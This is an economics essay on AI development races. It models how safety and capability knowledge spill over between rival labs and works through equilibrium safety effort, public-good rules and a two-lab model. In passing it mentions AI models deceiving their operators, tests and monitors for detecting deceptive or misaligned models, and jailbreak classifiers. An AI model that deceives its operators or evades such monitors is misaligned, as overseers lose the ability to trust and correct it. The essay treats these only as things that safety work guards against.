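# How Safety Knowledge and Capability Knowledge Spread Between Rival AI Developers

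## Races, spillovers and the four ways knowledge can spread

An AI race is a contest in which each developer gains from reaching a level of AI capability before its rivals. The racers may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states. Their research yields two kinds of knowledge. Safety knowledge, such as a test that catches a model deceiving its operators, lowers the chance that an AI system of a given capability causes a disaster. Capability knowledge, such as a training method that halves computing costs, makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. Either kind can spread to rivals with or without the other.

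In such a race, a disaster means an accident with an advanced AI system that harms every racer, not only the one that caused it. Human extinction would qualify, but so would less severe harm. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, mention irreparable damage to critical infrastructure, and point out that all firms would lose equally if the disaster led to a complete ban on the technology.

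Developers have worried about racing for years. In its Charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites, OpenAI expresses concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Some researchers object to the word "race" because talk of a race may encourage one. Bova and colleagues share this concern and mostly write "competition" instead. The word is hard to avoid, though, because much of this literature starts from a model of a race.

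### Cutting safety to finish first

That model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level p between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − p, so more safety lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and the winner then gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. The losers' safety levels no longer matter, because they built nothing.

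A team that loses to a safe winner gets a payoff, b, between that of a disaster and that of winning safely itself. Armstrong and colleagues instead use "enmity", e, which equals 1 − b. If b is 0, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster, and if b is 1, the team does not care who wins.

Suppose all teams have settled on the same p, and one team considers cutting its own by a small amount ε. The cut raises its score, and its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth p on average and losing is worth bp, so the switch from losing to winning is worth (1 − b)p, and the cut brings in ε(1 − b)p/μ. Against this, the team was going to win anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. Equilibrium, a set of choices from which no racer gains by changing its own choice alone, is where the gain and the cost balance:

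p = μ / (n(1 − b)), or p = 1 if the fraction exceeds 1.

When two teams race with μ = 1 and b = 0, each picks p = 1/2 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. If there are two teams and b rises to 1/2, both choose full safety. They also choose full safety if μ rises to 2 while b stays at 0, because when μ is high, a team's own capability decides the race and it gains little by skimping on safety.

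All this applies to teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues find more danger when teams do know, but that finding is more about secrecy than know-how. The model is also very simple. Each team moves once, safety subtracts from speed one for one, and nobody learns anything along the way. The lack of learning matters most for the spread of knowledge. A team's capability is fixed, and each unit of safety lowers its own score. Spillovers could be added to the model in two ways. A rival's discovery might raise a team's capability c, or it might reduce the score the team gives up for each unit of safety. Armstrong and colleagues do recommend sharing technologies and discoveries, but as a way to build trust and so reduce enmity.

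In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. More speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while more safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. The key quantity is the safety share, s, the fraction of a firm's effort that goes to safety. If the same industry resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger part of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

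Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though their expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Below that number, the expected payoff is positive. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

The same threshold determines how extra resources affect safety. They always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can also make it safer, because firms have room to invest in both speed and safety. With many firms, they make it more dangerous. Spillovers act like extra resources, because a firm that receives a useful finding from a rival saves effort, which it need not put into safety.

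The two models are built differently but have the same central mechanism, in which a racer keeps the whole benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the added danger. How much one racer could improve matters alone is less settled. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to caution should induce its rivals to slow down as well. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker response in a model with three labs. When one lab adopts the pace that would suit them all, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a rule binding every lab would bring.

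### What counts as a spillover

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) describes spillovers as benefits of one firm's research that flow to other firms without payment. In its model, two firms do research to lower their production costs. Firm i's cost per unit is A − x_i − βx_j, where A is the starting cost, x_i is the firm's own research, x_j is its rival's, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the rival's research spills over. At β = 0.3, ten units of a rival's research lower a firm's unit cost as much as three units of its own.

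In an AI race, a spillover is knowledge that one racer produced and another can use, whether the producer published it, an insider leaked it, a spy stole it or the rival inferred it. Know-how counts, such as a training recipe, a data mixture or a procedure for checking whether a model is hiding its reasoning. Information about how far ahead a rival is does not count, though it does affect how racers behave. For example, a lab that hears that a competitor's unreleased model can run a research project for a week without help has learned something about its position in the race, but it cannot use the news to build anything.

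Real news often mixes know-how with news about position. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing AI information from 2.5 months in the future. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and it covers algorithmic advances and safety research, which are know-how, as well as model capabilities, which are mostly news about position. Still, it suggests that an outsider is months behind rather than years.

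### The channels

Publication is the simplest channel. A lab releases a paper, code or the trained model itself, and anyone may use it. Labs have more control over this channel than over the others, so they can publish their safety work and withhold their capability work.

Control is weaker over what people know, and staff who move to a competitor take their experience with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, explains why capability know-how is hard to protect. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, form one digital object that a company can guard. The techniques behind them are scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the expertise of staff, and some can pass in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. This also makes it easier for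 insiders to leak techniques without permission and for outsiders to steal them. RAND reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who acquired one year's worth of improvements would get nearly three times as much out of the same chips.

A rival can also learn from the product. In AI this often means distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One expected companies to withhold their best base models, partly for fear of distillation, and to sell weaker models distilled from them. Of the 20 who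 gave a clear answer about models that can do AI research, half expected labs to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected public release.

The last channel is independent rediscovery. If a rival finds the same technique entirely by itself, no knowledge passes between the two companies, but the producer still loses its exclusive hold. Knowing that a technique is possible also shortens a rival's search. Rediscovery therefore limits what secrecy can achieve, even when security is good.

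There are no comparable measurements of these channels for AI, but there are for older industries. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research executives in 130 American lines of business to rate ways of learning about a rival's new technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, independent research scored 5.0 and reverse engineering 4.8. Hiring the rival's researchers scored about 4.1, as did reading publications or attending technical meetings, while conversations with the rival's employees scored 3.6. For new production processes, reverse engineering scored only 4.1, presumably because a finished product reveals less about how it was made than about its design.

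That gap between products and processes may also exist in AI. A rival with access to a released model can observe and copy many of its abilities, but can learn little from it about the process behind it, such as the tests run before release, the warning signs the developer looked for and the models it decided not to ship. Copying from products may therefore spread capability more readily than safety. However, the survey describes manufacturing in the 1980s and treats each industry's technology as a single category, so it cannot confirm this.

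### Two rates, four mixes

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin needed only one β because their firms did only one kind of research. An AI race needs two. The safety spillover rate, σ, is the share of one racer's safety work that rivals can use, and the capability spillover rate, κ, is the share of its capability work that they can use. Both run from 0 to 1.

Suppose two labs each have 100 units of effort. Lab A puts 80 into capability and 20 into safety, and lab B puts in 60 and 40. Half of each lab's safety knowledge reaches its rival (σ = 0.5), as does a quarter of its capability knowledge (κ = 0.25). Lab A can then draw on 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 units of safety knowledge and 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 95 units of capability knowledge, while lab B has 50 and 80. Lab A put 20 more units of effort into capability than lab B but leads by only 15. In general, the lead is (1 − κ) times the difference in capability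 effort, so a higher κ reduces the reward for racing. A higher σ does not change the lead, and it gives each lab more safety knowledge for the same effort.

Gan works out what happens at κ = 1, which would require every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger its research adds because that research advances the frontier they all share. The labs therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's illustrative calibration, racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, while labs moving at the coordinated pace take 69. Actual open releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals.

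Both rates are single numbers that leave out the delay, even though a safety technique is no help if it arrives after the race is over. The simple sum also assumes that the labs' discoveries do not overlap, so it counts a discovery twice when two labs have both made it.

High and low values of the two rates give four mixes:

| Mix | σ | κ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | high | high | A lab releases a model's weights with its training recipe and its safety tests |
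| Both closed | low | low | A lab uses its best research model only in-house and publishes neither its methods nor its safety findings |
| Safety open, capability closed | high | low | A lab publishes a way to detect deceptive models and keeps its training recipe secret |
| Capability open, safety closed | low | high | A rival distils a lab's product, while the lab's safety tests and monitoring methods stay private |

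Labs do not fully control which of the four ways their knowledge spreads. A lab that intends to share only its safety work may still lose its training secrets to a departing employee, leaving both kinds of knowledge open. Keeping both kinds closed is also hard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a consistent finding among economists that intangible assets such as algorithms spill over more often than other assets, and nearly all safety and capability research in AI is intangible. Openness also takes more forms than two spillover rates can describe, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out.

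A piece of research can also advance both safety and capability. The dual-use share, λ, is the fraction of a piece of safety work that also raises capability. It is easy to confuse with κ, which measures what moves between labs, because *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses "capability spillover" for safety computing that speeds up a lab's own capability work. That effect stays within one lab, so it is λ.

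It is not obvious, even for σ, how the mix changes the effort that racers put into safety, and with it the risk of a disaster. A lab that receives good safety research from its rivals might build on it, or cut its own safety budget and spend the savings on speed.

The other question is which mix a planner who could set both rates in everyone's interest should want. Gan's coordinated pace maximises only the labs' joint payoff, leaving out their customers and the people outside the industry whom a disaster would harm. A government that also counted those people might choose a different mix from the one the labs would agree on.

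## When safety knowledge is a public good

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily stop others from using it. A stable climate is both. Ocean fish are non-excludable but rival, because any boat can catch them and each catch leaves fewer. A subscription journal is non-rival but excludable, and economists call it a club good. An oil reserve is rival and excludable, like most things people buy. These examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

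Safety knowledge is always non-rival, so two labs can run the same check for deceptive behaviour without interfering with each other. Whether it is excludable depends on whether its producer publishes it. A lab cannot take back a method it has published, so that method is a public good. A method that a lab keeps in-house is a club good with one member, at least until an employee leaves or a rival works it out. The safety spillover rate, σ, therefore depends partly on what labs choose to publish.

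Some methods hardly transfer even when a lab publishes everything about them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for catching jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The system includes a probe, a small detector that monitors the model while it writes, and a classifier that Anthropic trained from its own Claude Haiku 4.5. A competitor can read about the method, but it has to train its own versions on its own models, which takes data, chips and skilled staff. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, research money and specialised staff are all rival and excludable.

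Safety work lowers the chance of disaster, and that lower risk is a public good even when the knowledge behind it is not. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for AI training data, notes that people can benefit from the safe operation of an AI system without paying for it, and that any number of people can benefit. A lab that keeps its safety methods secret still protects its rivals whenever those methods prevent a disaster that would have harmed them too. Rivals benefit again if they can use the methods themselves. Both benefits tempt labs to free ride, spending less on safety because they benefit from what other labs spend. The temptation is weaker if customers prefer safer products.

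### Knowing a method and paying to use it

A lab that gets a safety method for free still has to apply it to its own systems, which can take substantial computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on an AI processor, reports that Anthropic's first jailbreak classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to answer users by 23.7 percent. With that increase in computing power, a company that needs 100,000 chips to serve its customers would need nearly 24,000 more.

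Better knowledge can reduce the computing power that safeguards use. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 3.5 percent of its predecessor's computing overhead, and testers found serious weaknesses in it at about a quarter of the earlier rate. Anthropic estimates the remaining overhead at roughly 1 percent of computing power. A rival that copied the newer design would therefore gain more than one that copied the first. Other safeguards still use a lot of computing power. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it work with tools, and according to *Exstill*, the company describes the computing overhead as significant.

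Computing power is only one of the burdens of safety work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes how a developer that slows down to restrict dangerous capabilities, or to secure its model weights against theft, loses ground to competitors while the safety benefits go to society at large. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds the same split in preparing for emergencies, where many people benefit but the burden falls on whoever slows development, limits what a product may be used for or pays for standby capacity. Publishing a safety method does not remove any of these burdens.

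Labs therefore use published methods unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that nearly all developers of leading models use adversarial training, in which they attack a model and train it to resist. Researchers also publish tools for interpreting a model's internal workings, but these have had little use in production. Cost is not the only reason, because these tools are also less proven. The report warns that effective safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, because developers differ in whether and how they adopt them.

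Gan's formal model treats safety knowledge as a stock that a lab builds up with computing power. In the illustrative calibration, a lab that uses 5 percent of its computing power on safety for a year cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. The model assumes that this knowledge keeps working without any more computing power. That is reasonable for a discovery about how to train a model, but not for a monitor, which needs computing power for every answer it reads.

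### Three ways that efforts add up

How much a free method helps everyone also depends on how the racers' separate efforts combine into common safety. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) sets out three rules for combining efforts. Under the sum rule, every contribution counts. Under the best-effort rule, only the largest counts, and under the weakest-effort rule, only the smallest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city's defences. The sum rule applies if the builders all add to one wall and its overall strength matters. The best-effort rule applies if there are several walls and only the highest matters. The weakest-effort rule applies if the enemy will attack one wall at its lowest point.

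Varian works out who supplies the effort under each rule. Each party gains v if the system holds, each unit of effort costs c, and each extra unit improves the odds by less than the one before. A party acting alone adds effort until the last unit is worth only what it costs, so a party with a higher ratio of v to c supplies more. Suppose one party would supply 10 units alone and the other 4. Under the sum rule, the first party supplies all 10 and the second supplies nothing, because 10 units is already more than it would supply alone. The same happens under the best-effort rule. Under the weakest-effort rule, neither party gains by doing more than the other, so each supplies at most 4 units.

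In Hirshleifer's analysis, parties supply too little of a public good under all three rules, but the shortfall is largest under best effort and smallest under weakest effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn under each rule, and the results strongly supported the theory.

Developers' safety efforts combine differently in research and in application. Research is closest to a best-effort good, where the most successful lab sets the level for everyone, or to a sum when many small findings build on one another. Once one lab has published a good way to detect deception, a second lab adds little by finding it again. Application is closer to a weakest-effort good, where the least careful lab sets the level, because a disaster at any one lab harms every developer, however careful the others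 were.

Suppose three labs are building advanced systems, and that the chance of causing a disaster is 2 percent for lab A, 4 percent for lab B and 30 percent for lab C. Lab A then publishes a method that halves the risk at any lab that applies it. If the labs' accidents are independent, the common risk changes as follows:

| Labs that apply the method | A | B | C | Chance of at least one disaster |
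|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 30% | 34% |
| A and B | 1% | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| C only | 2% | 4% | 15% | 20% |
| All three | 1% | 2% | 15% | 18% |

When the two careful labs, A and B, adopt the method and the careless one, C, ignores it, the common risk barely falls, even though the method is free and works well. This is close to the weakest-effort rule, under which the precautions of A and B would not reduce the risk at all. Lab C may also be the least likely to adopt the method, since whatever made it careless, such as being behind in the race, also makes the burden of applying the method harder to accept.

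Adding racers makes this worse. Varian finds that if new parties vary in how hard they find effort, a system that depends on the weakest effort becomes less reliable as parties join, because the group is more likely to include one that finds effort hard. A system that depends on the sum of efforts becomes more reliable, because the group is more likely to include one that finds effort easy. Neither Varian nor Hirshleifer models a race, in which the least careful party has a further reason not to take more care.

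Varian's remedy for the weakest-effort case is a standard of due care. A court sets a level of effort, and after a failure any party that fell short of it pays for the others' losses. American nuclear power companies set up a comparable system after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations collects and spreads good practice, and also inspects and grades plants. The industry's mutual insurer covers only companies that belong to the institute, and federal regulators can revoke a licence if peer pressure fails. The inspections, the insurance rule and the threat of losing a licence put pressure on plants that might not otherwise use the shared knowledge.

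### The public-good idea applied to states

Blomquist and colleagues apply all three rules to international AI safety. Under the sum rule, they suggest that states develop standards for safety assessment together, with broad participation because developers may otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Under the weakest-effort rule, they recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, much as disease control depends on surveillance in every country. For breakthroughs that fit the best-effort rule, perhaps in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), they would concentrate resources on a few hard problems and then share the solutions with everyone.

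The report distinguishes the public good, AI that operates safely, from the tools that help provide it. These tools include testing methods, standards and trained institutions, and some of them are excludable or rival. A state may keep a testing method to itself for the sake of a technological lead, even though it would gain from safer AI in other countries. States may also limit spending on safety because they fear that a competitor will put the same money into military or economic uses of AI. The report raises the possibility that a powerful state has enough at stake to supply a public good alone, whatever others contribute, but warns that great powers acting separately could also intensify the race.

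The paper identifies several limits to the public-good framing. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may feel less pressure to act, though they can do the most. Companies may also invest less in safety research if others expect them to share the results and still pay the whole cost. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a limit on their development, imposed by the countries that created most of the risk. Some safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. The paper proposes a research agenda rather than a policy. Its evidence consists of comparisons with climate, health and nuclear safety, and it does not measure how much any lab or state underinvests.

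### Why racers may supply too little safety research

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives a more specific reason to expect a shortage, based on two features of exploratory research. Companies pay a fixed cost up front, and much of the benefit goes to others. If a safety project cost $10 million and was worth $4 million to each of five labs, it would be worth $20 million to the labs together, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose $6 million. Competition adds to the problem because each firm sells less in a crowded market and so has less output over which to spread the cost.

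The argument does not apply to all safety research. Companies have put a great deal of work into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, expects the shortage to be in research that opens new fields. In 2025, his examples of young fields included the study of how to use AI systems safely without trusting them and the testing of models for dangerous capabilities.

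Trout proposes that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer. The insurer would bear the losses of all its policyholders, so it would keep more of the benefit of safety research than any one developer. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes. Trout concedes that an insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to its customers' existing products. He works for a company that insures AI, although he writes that it did not fund the research. The evidence from other industries is thin. One study found more investment in pollution control in concentrated industries, where firms face less competition, but later work contradicted it.

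A company that invests in safety can lose part of the benefit to its customers as well as to its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The provider pays for safety training that benefits all the firms, and each firm can add training of its own. Accidents, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the firms money but not the provider. The provider profits from safety only through the access fees it negotiates with each firm, so its reward depends on its bargaining power.

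The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and gets half of the gain from each deal, and its training transfers to the firms' tasks with strongly diminishing returns (an exponent of 0.5 in Tsoy's formula). If the firms still do some training themselves, the provider does only a quarter as much safety training as would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would collectively pay for more, but each negotiates alone. They make up the difference with their own training, so in this case the chatbots are no less safe and the loss is the extra expense. Safety can fall short when the provider does all the training.

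But Tsoy also finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents that become rarer as developers add training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Providers probably have less incentive to prevent catastrophes. A travel agency that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to pay the provider to prevent them, but most people harmed by a catastrophe would have no contract with any provider.

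## How the two spillover rates set safety effort: a worked model

When labs share safety knowledge, each can use the others' findings but has less reason to produce its own. This section uses a model of two labs to put numbers on both effects and on what happens when capability knowledge also leaks. The model combines standard parts from published work. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

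### The parts of the model

Labs A and B each have one unit of effort. Lab i spends a share s_i on safety and the rest, c_i = 1 − s_i, on capability. It can also use part of its rival's work, so its usable knowledge is:

- safety: S_i = s_i + σs_j
- capability: K_i = c_i + κc_j

These sums have the same form as the x_i + βx_j of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin.

Lab i wins the race with probability K_i^m / (K_i^m + K_j^m). The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small capability lead raises the chance of winning. A lab with 10 percent more usable capability than its rival wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 55 percent if m is 2 and 72 percent if m is 10.

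The idea of decisiveness comes from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Its main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how far extra effort would move a country ahead, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was soon spending heavily and pressing ahead despite safety worries. Decisiveness is hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from the certainty that politicians and scientists expressed.

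The winner deploys its system and avoids disaster with probability S/2, where S is its usable safety knowledge. Dividing by 2 keeps this probability from exceeding 1, because S can reach 2 when σ is 1. It also means that a lab without spillovers would cause a disaster half the time even if it spent everything on safety. The model's absolute risks therefore mean little, and only comparisons between cases are useful.

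A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss b and a disaster 0. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same payoffs but write 1 − η for b. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, also split each lab's resources between safety and capability and use relative capability to decide the winner.

### Where the labs settle

If P is lab A's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

P × S_A/2 + (1 − P) × b × S_B/2.

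Suppose both labs devote the same share s of their effort to safety, so each wins half the time. Lab A then considers moving a small amount, ε, from capability to safety.

The move benefits lab A in two ways. Lab A's usable safety rises by ε, which makes a win by lab A safer by ε/2. Since lab A wins half the time, this is worth ε/4. Lab B's usable safety rises by σε, and lab A values a safe win by lab B at b, so this adds bσε/4.

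The move also lowers lab A's chance of winning. Lab A's usable capability falls by ε, and lab B's falls by κε because lab B was using some of the work that lab A has stopped doing. Relative to lab B, lab A loses a fraction (1 − κ)ε/K of its capability, where K is both labs' starting capability. In an even race, lab A's chance of winning falls by m/4 times that fraction. Winning instead of losing is worth (1 − b)S/2, so the lower chance of winning reduces lab A's expected payoff by m(1 − κ)(1 − b)Sε/(8K).

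In equilibrium the benefits equal the cost, which gives

S/K = (1 + bσ) / [(m/2)(1 − b)(1 − κ)].

Since S = (1 + σ)s and K = (1 + κ)(1 − s), the safety share is

s = 1/(1 + R), where R = (m/2) × (1 − b) × (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) × (1 + σ)/(1 + bσ).

R measures the pull towards racing. Each lab puts half its effort into safety if R is 1, and a quarter if R is 3.

When b = 0, the safety effort at which a lab's small gains and losses balance is its best choice overall, rather than its worst choice or only a local best. The lab's payoff is then its chance of winning times S/2, and the logarithm of that product is a sum of two terms. Each term has diminishing returns to the effort behind it, so the sum has a single peak. For example, if m = 2, nothing spills over and lab B's safety effort is 0.50, lab A's payoff is 0.118 at a safety effort of 0.40, 0.125 at 0.50 and 0.117 at 0.60.

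When b and σ are both above 0, a lab can also give up the race, put all its effort into safety and let its rival win with the benefit of that work. This is never better than following the formula at m = 2 and κ = 0, but it can be in a very decisive race. With m = 10, b = 0.5, σ = 1 and κ = 0, a lab's payoff is 0.17 if it follows the formula and 0.31 if it gives up, so the formula no longer describes an equilibrium.

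### Four mixes compared

The table uses m = 2 and b = 0, so a rival's safe win is as bad for a lab as a disaster. Its rows are the four mixes of open and closed knowledge, except that "open" capability here means that half of it leaks.

| Mix | σ | κ | Safety share s | Usable safety S | Usable capability K | S/K | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 75% |
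| Safety open | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 67% |
| Capability half open | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 2 | 63% |
| Safety open, capability half open | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2 | 40% |

When both labs publish all their safety work, each free rides on the other's and cuts its own safety effort by a third, from 0.50 to 0.33. Lab B's findings make lab A's system safer, so winning becomes more valuable to lab A, and another unit of its own safety work adds proportionally less safety. Lab A therefore moves effort into capability, and lab B does the same.

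Usable safety still rises, because each lab's effort of 0.33 now benefits both. It reaches 0.67, whereas it would have doubled to 1.00 if the labs had kept their effort at 0.50, so free riding removes two thirds of the possible gain. In general, when b = 0, the labs keep a fraction 1/(1 + 2R) of the gain from full publication, where R is the pull towards racing before they published. If half of capability leaks, R starts at 1/3 and the labs keep 60 percent. If no capability leaks and m is 4, R starts at 2 and they keep only 20 percent. Publishing safety work therefore helps least when the pull towards racing is strongest, which is when it is most needed.

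Capability spillover raises the share of effort that labs put into safety, the opposite of safety spillover's effect. When half of each lab's capability work reaches its rival, the safety share rises from 0.50 to 0.75 because racing gives a lab less advantage. Usable capability falls from 0.50 to 0.38, even though each lab can now use half its rival's work. But at m = 10, usable capability rises from 0.83 to 0.94, because the labs keep racing and more of their work reaches each other. The safety share still rises in that case.

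As κ approaches 1, s approaches 1 and capability research stops altogether. This extreme result arises because the labs in the two-lab model want capability only to win. The labs in Gan's model also gain from finishing sooner, so they slow down without stopping. Gan also measures the two effects of full publication separately. In the illustrative calibration, racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Ending the contest alone cuts those figures to 0.33 percent and 12 percent, and making each lab bear all the danger it adds cuts them further, to 0.06 percent and 6 percent. The two-lab model includes only the first effect.

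In the last row of the table, both kinds of knowledge spread, and the two effects reinforce each other. The spread of capability knowledge keeps the labs from putting what they save on safety research into racing. Usable safety reaches 1.20, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent, compared with 67 percent when only safety knowledge spreads.

### When a safe loss is worth something

When b = 0, σ drops out of the formula for S/K, so publishing safety work doesn't change the balance between the two kinds of knowledge. In the table, publishing all safety work raises usable safety by a third, from 0.50 to 0.67, but it also raises usable capability by a third.

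This changes if a lab would rather see its rival win safely than see a disaster. At b = 0.5, with m = 2 and κ = 0, each lab spends 0.67 on safety when nothing spills over and 0.60 when all safety work does. Effort falls by only a tenth, while S/K rises from 2 to 3. Safety work that reaches the rival now protects the lab that did it when the rival wins, which offsets much of the temptation to free ride.

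Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a less favourable result in a different way. In one version of their model, the risk of disaster depends on a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety, as it might if both states ran dangerous tests. If the two count equally and b is 0.1, states that do not know their own capabilities choose 45 percent less safety than when only the winner's safety counts. Because the weights add up to one, the rival's effort replaces part of a state's own instead of adding to it, so overall safety falls along with effort.

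The model would give a similar result if usable safety were the average of the labs' efforts instead of their sum. The labs would make the same choices, and full publication would reduce usable safety from 0.50 to 0.33. The average is more accurate when the labs' findings largely duplicate each other, and the sum is more accurate when they work on different problems. The benefit of publishing therefore depends on how much the labs' research overlaps.

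### Which results survive other assumptions

If the chance of safety is S/2, a method protects a powerful system as well as a weak one. Jensen and colleagues let safety become harder as performance rises, at a rate they call θ. In the simplest version of their formula, the odds of avoiding disaster are S/K^θ. When θ is 1, a lab with S/K = 2 has odds of two to one, or a two-in-three chance of avoiding disaster. When θ is 2, doubling capability requires four times as much safety knowledge to keep the odds the same.

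With θ = 1 and b = 0, the labs choose the same safety shares as before. A lab's own S + K stays constant when it moves effort between safety and capability, so it faces the same trade-off. Only the risk of disaster changes, and it now depends on S/K alone. Publishing safety work therefore has no effect on that risk, while capability leaks still reduce it.

Two other assumptions matter as much. So far only the winner could cause a disaster, but in the main case of Jensen and colleagues, any lab can. A disaster at either lab then costs both of them everything. The contest could also depend on the gap between the labs' capabilities instead of their ratio. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this form, and so does Gan, with arrival dates in place of capabilities. The table gives the chance of disaster under each assumption. All rows use b = 0 and m = 2 except the last, which uses m = 4 so that it starts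 from the same safety share of 0.50. Figures are comparable along a row but not down a column.

| Assumption | Both closed | Safety open | Capability half open | Safety open, capability half open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75% | 67% | 63% | 40% |
| Odds of safety are S/K | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Odds of safety are S/K² | 33% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Either lab can cause a disaster | 94% | 75% | 86% | 44% |
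| Either lab can, and odds are S/K | 75% | 66% | 46% | 42% |
| Contest depends on the gap in capability | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

In every row, and so under every change, letting half of capability knowledge spread lowers the chance of disaster, whether or not safety work is open.

The benefit of publishing safety work depends much more on the model's assumptions. If the odds of avoiding disaster are S/K², publication makes disaster slightly more likely, because the labs move the effort they save into capability and the danger grows faster than the protection. If the contest depends on the gap in capability rather than the ratio, free riding cancels the benefit entirely. Each lab halves its safety effort, from 0.50 to 0.25, and usable safety stays at 0.50. The labs move all the effort they save into the race because, unlike in the ratio version, extra capability doesn't matter less as both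 labs accumulate more of it.

Free riding can also disappear. If either lab can cause a disaster and a method protects strong and weak systems equally, each lab spends 0.50 on safety whatever σ is. Lab A needs lab B's system to be safe even when lab A wins, so the safety work it shares protects it fully. This extra incentive exactly offsets the temptation to free ride, so full publication doubles usable safety.

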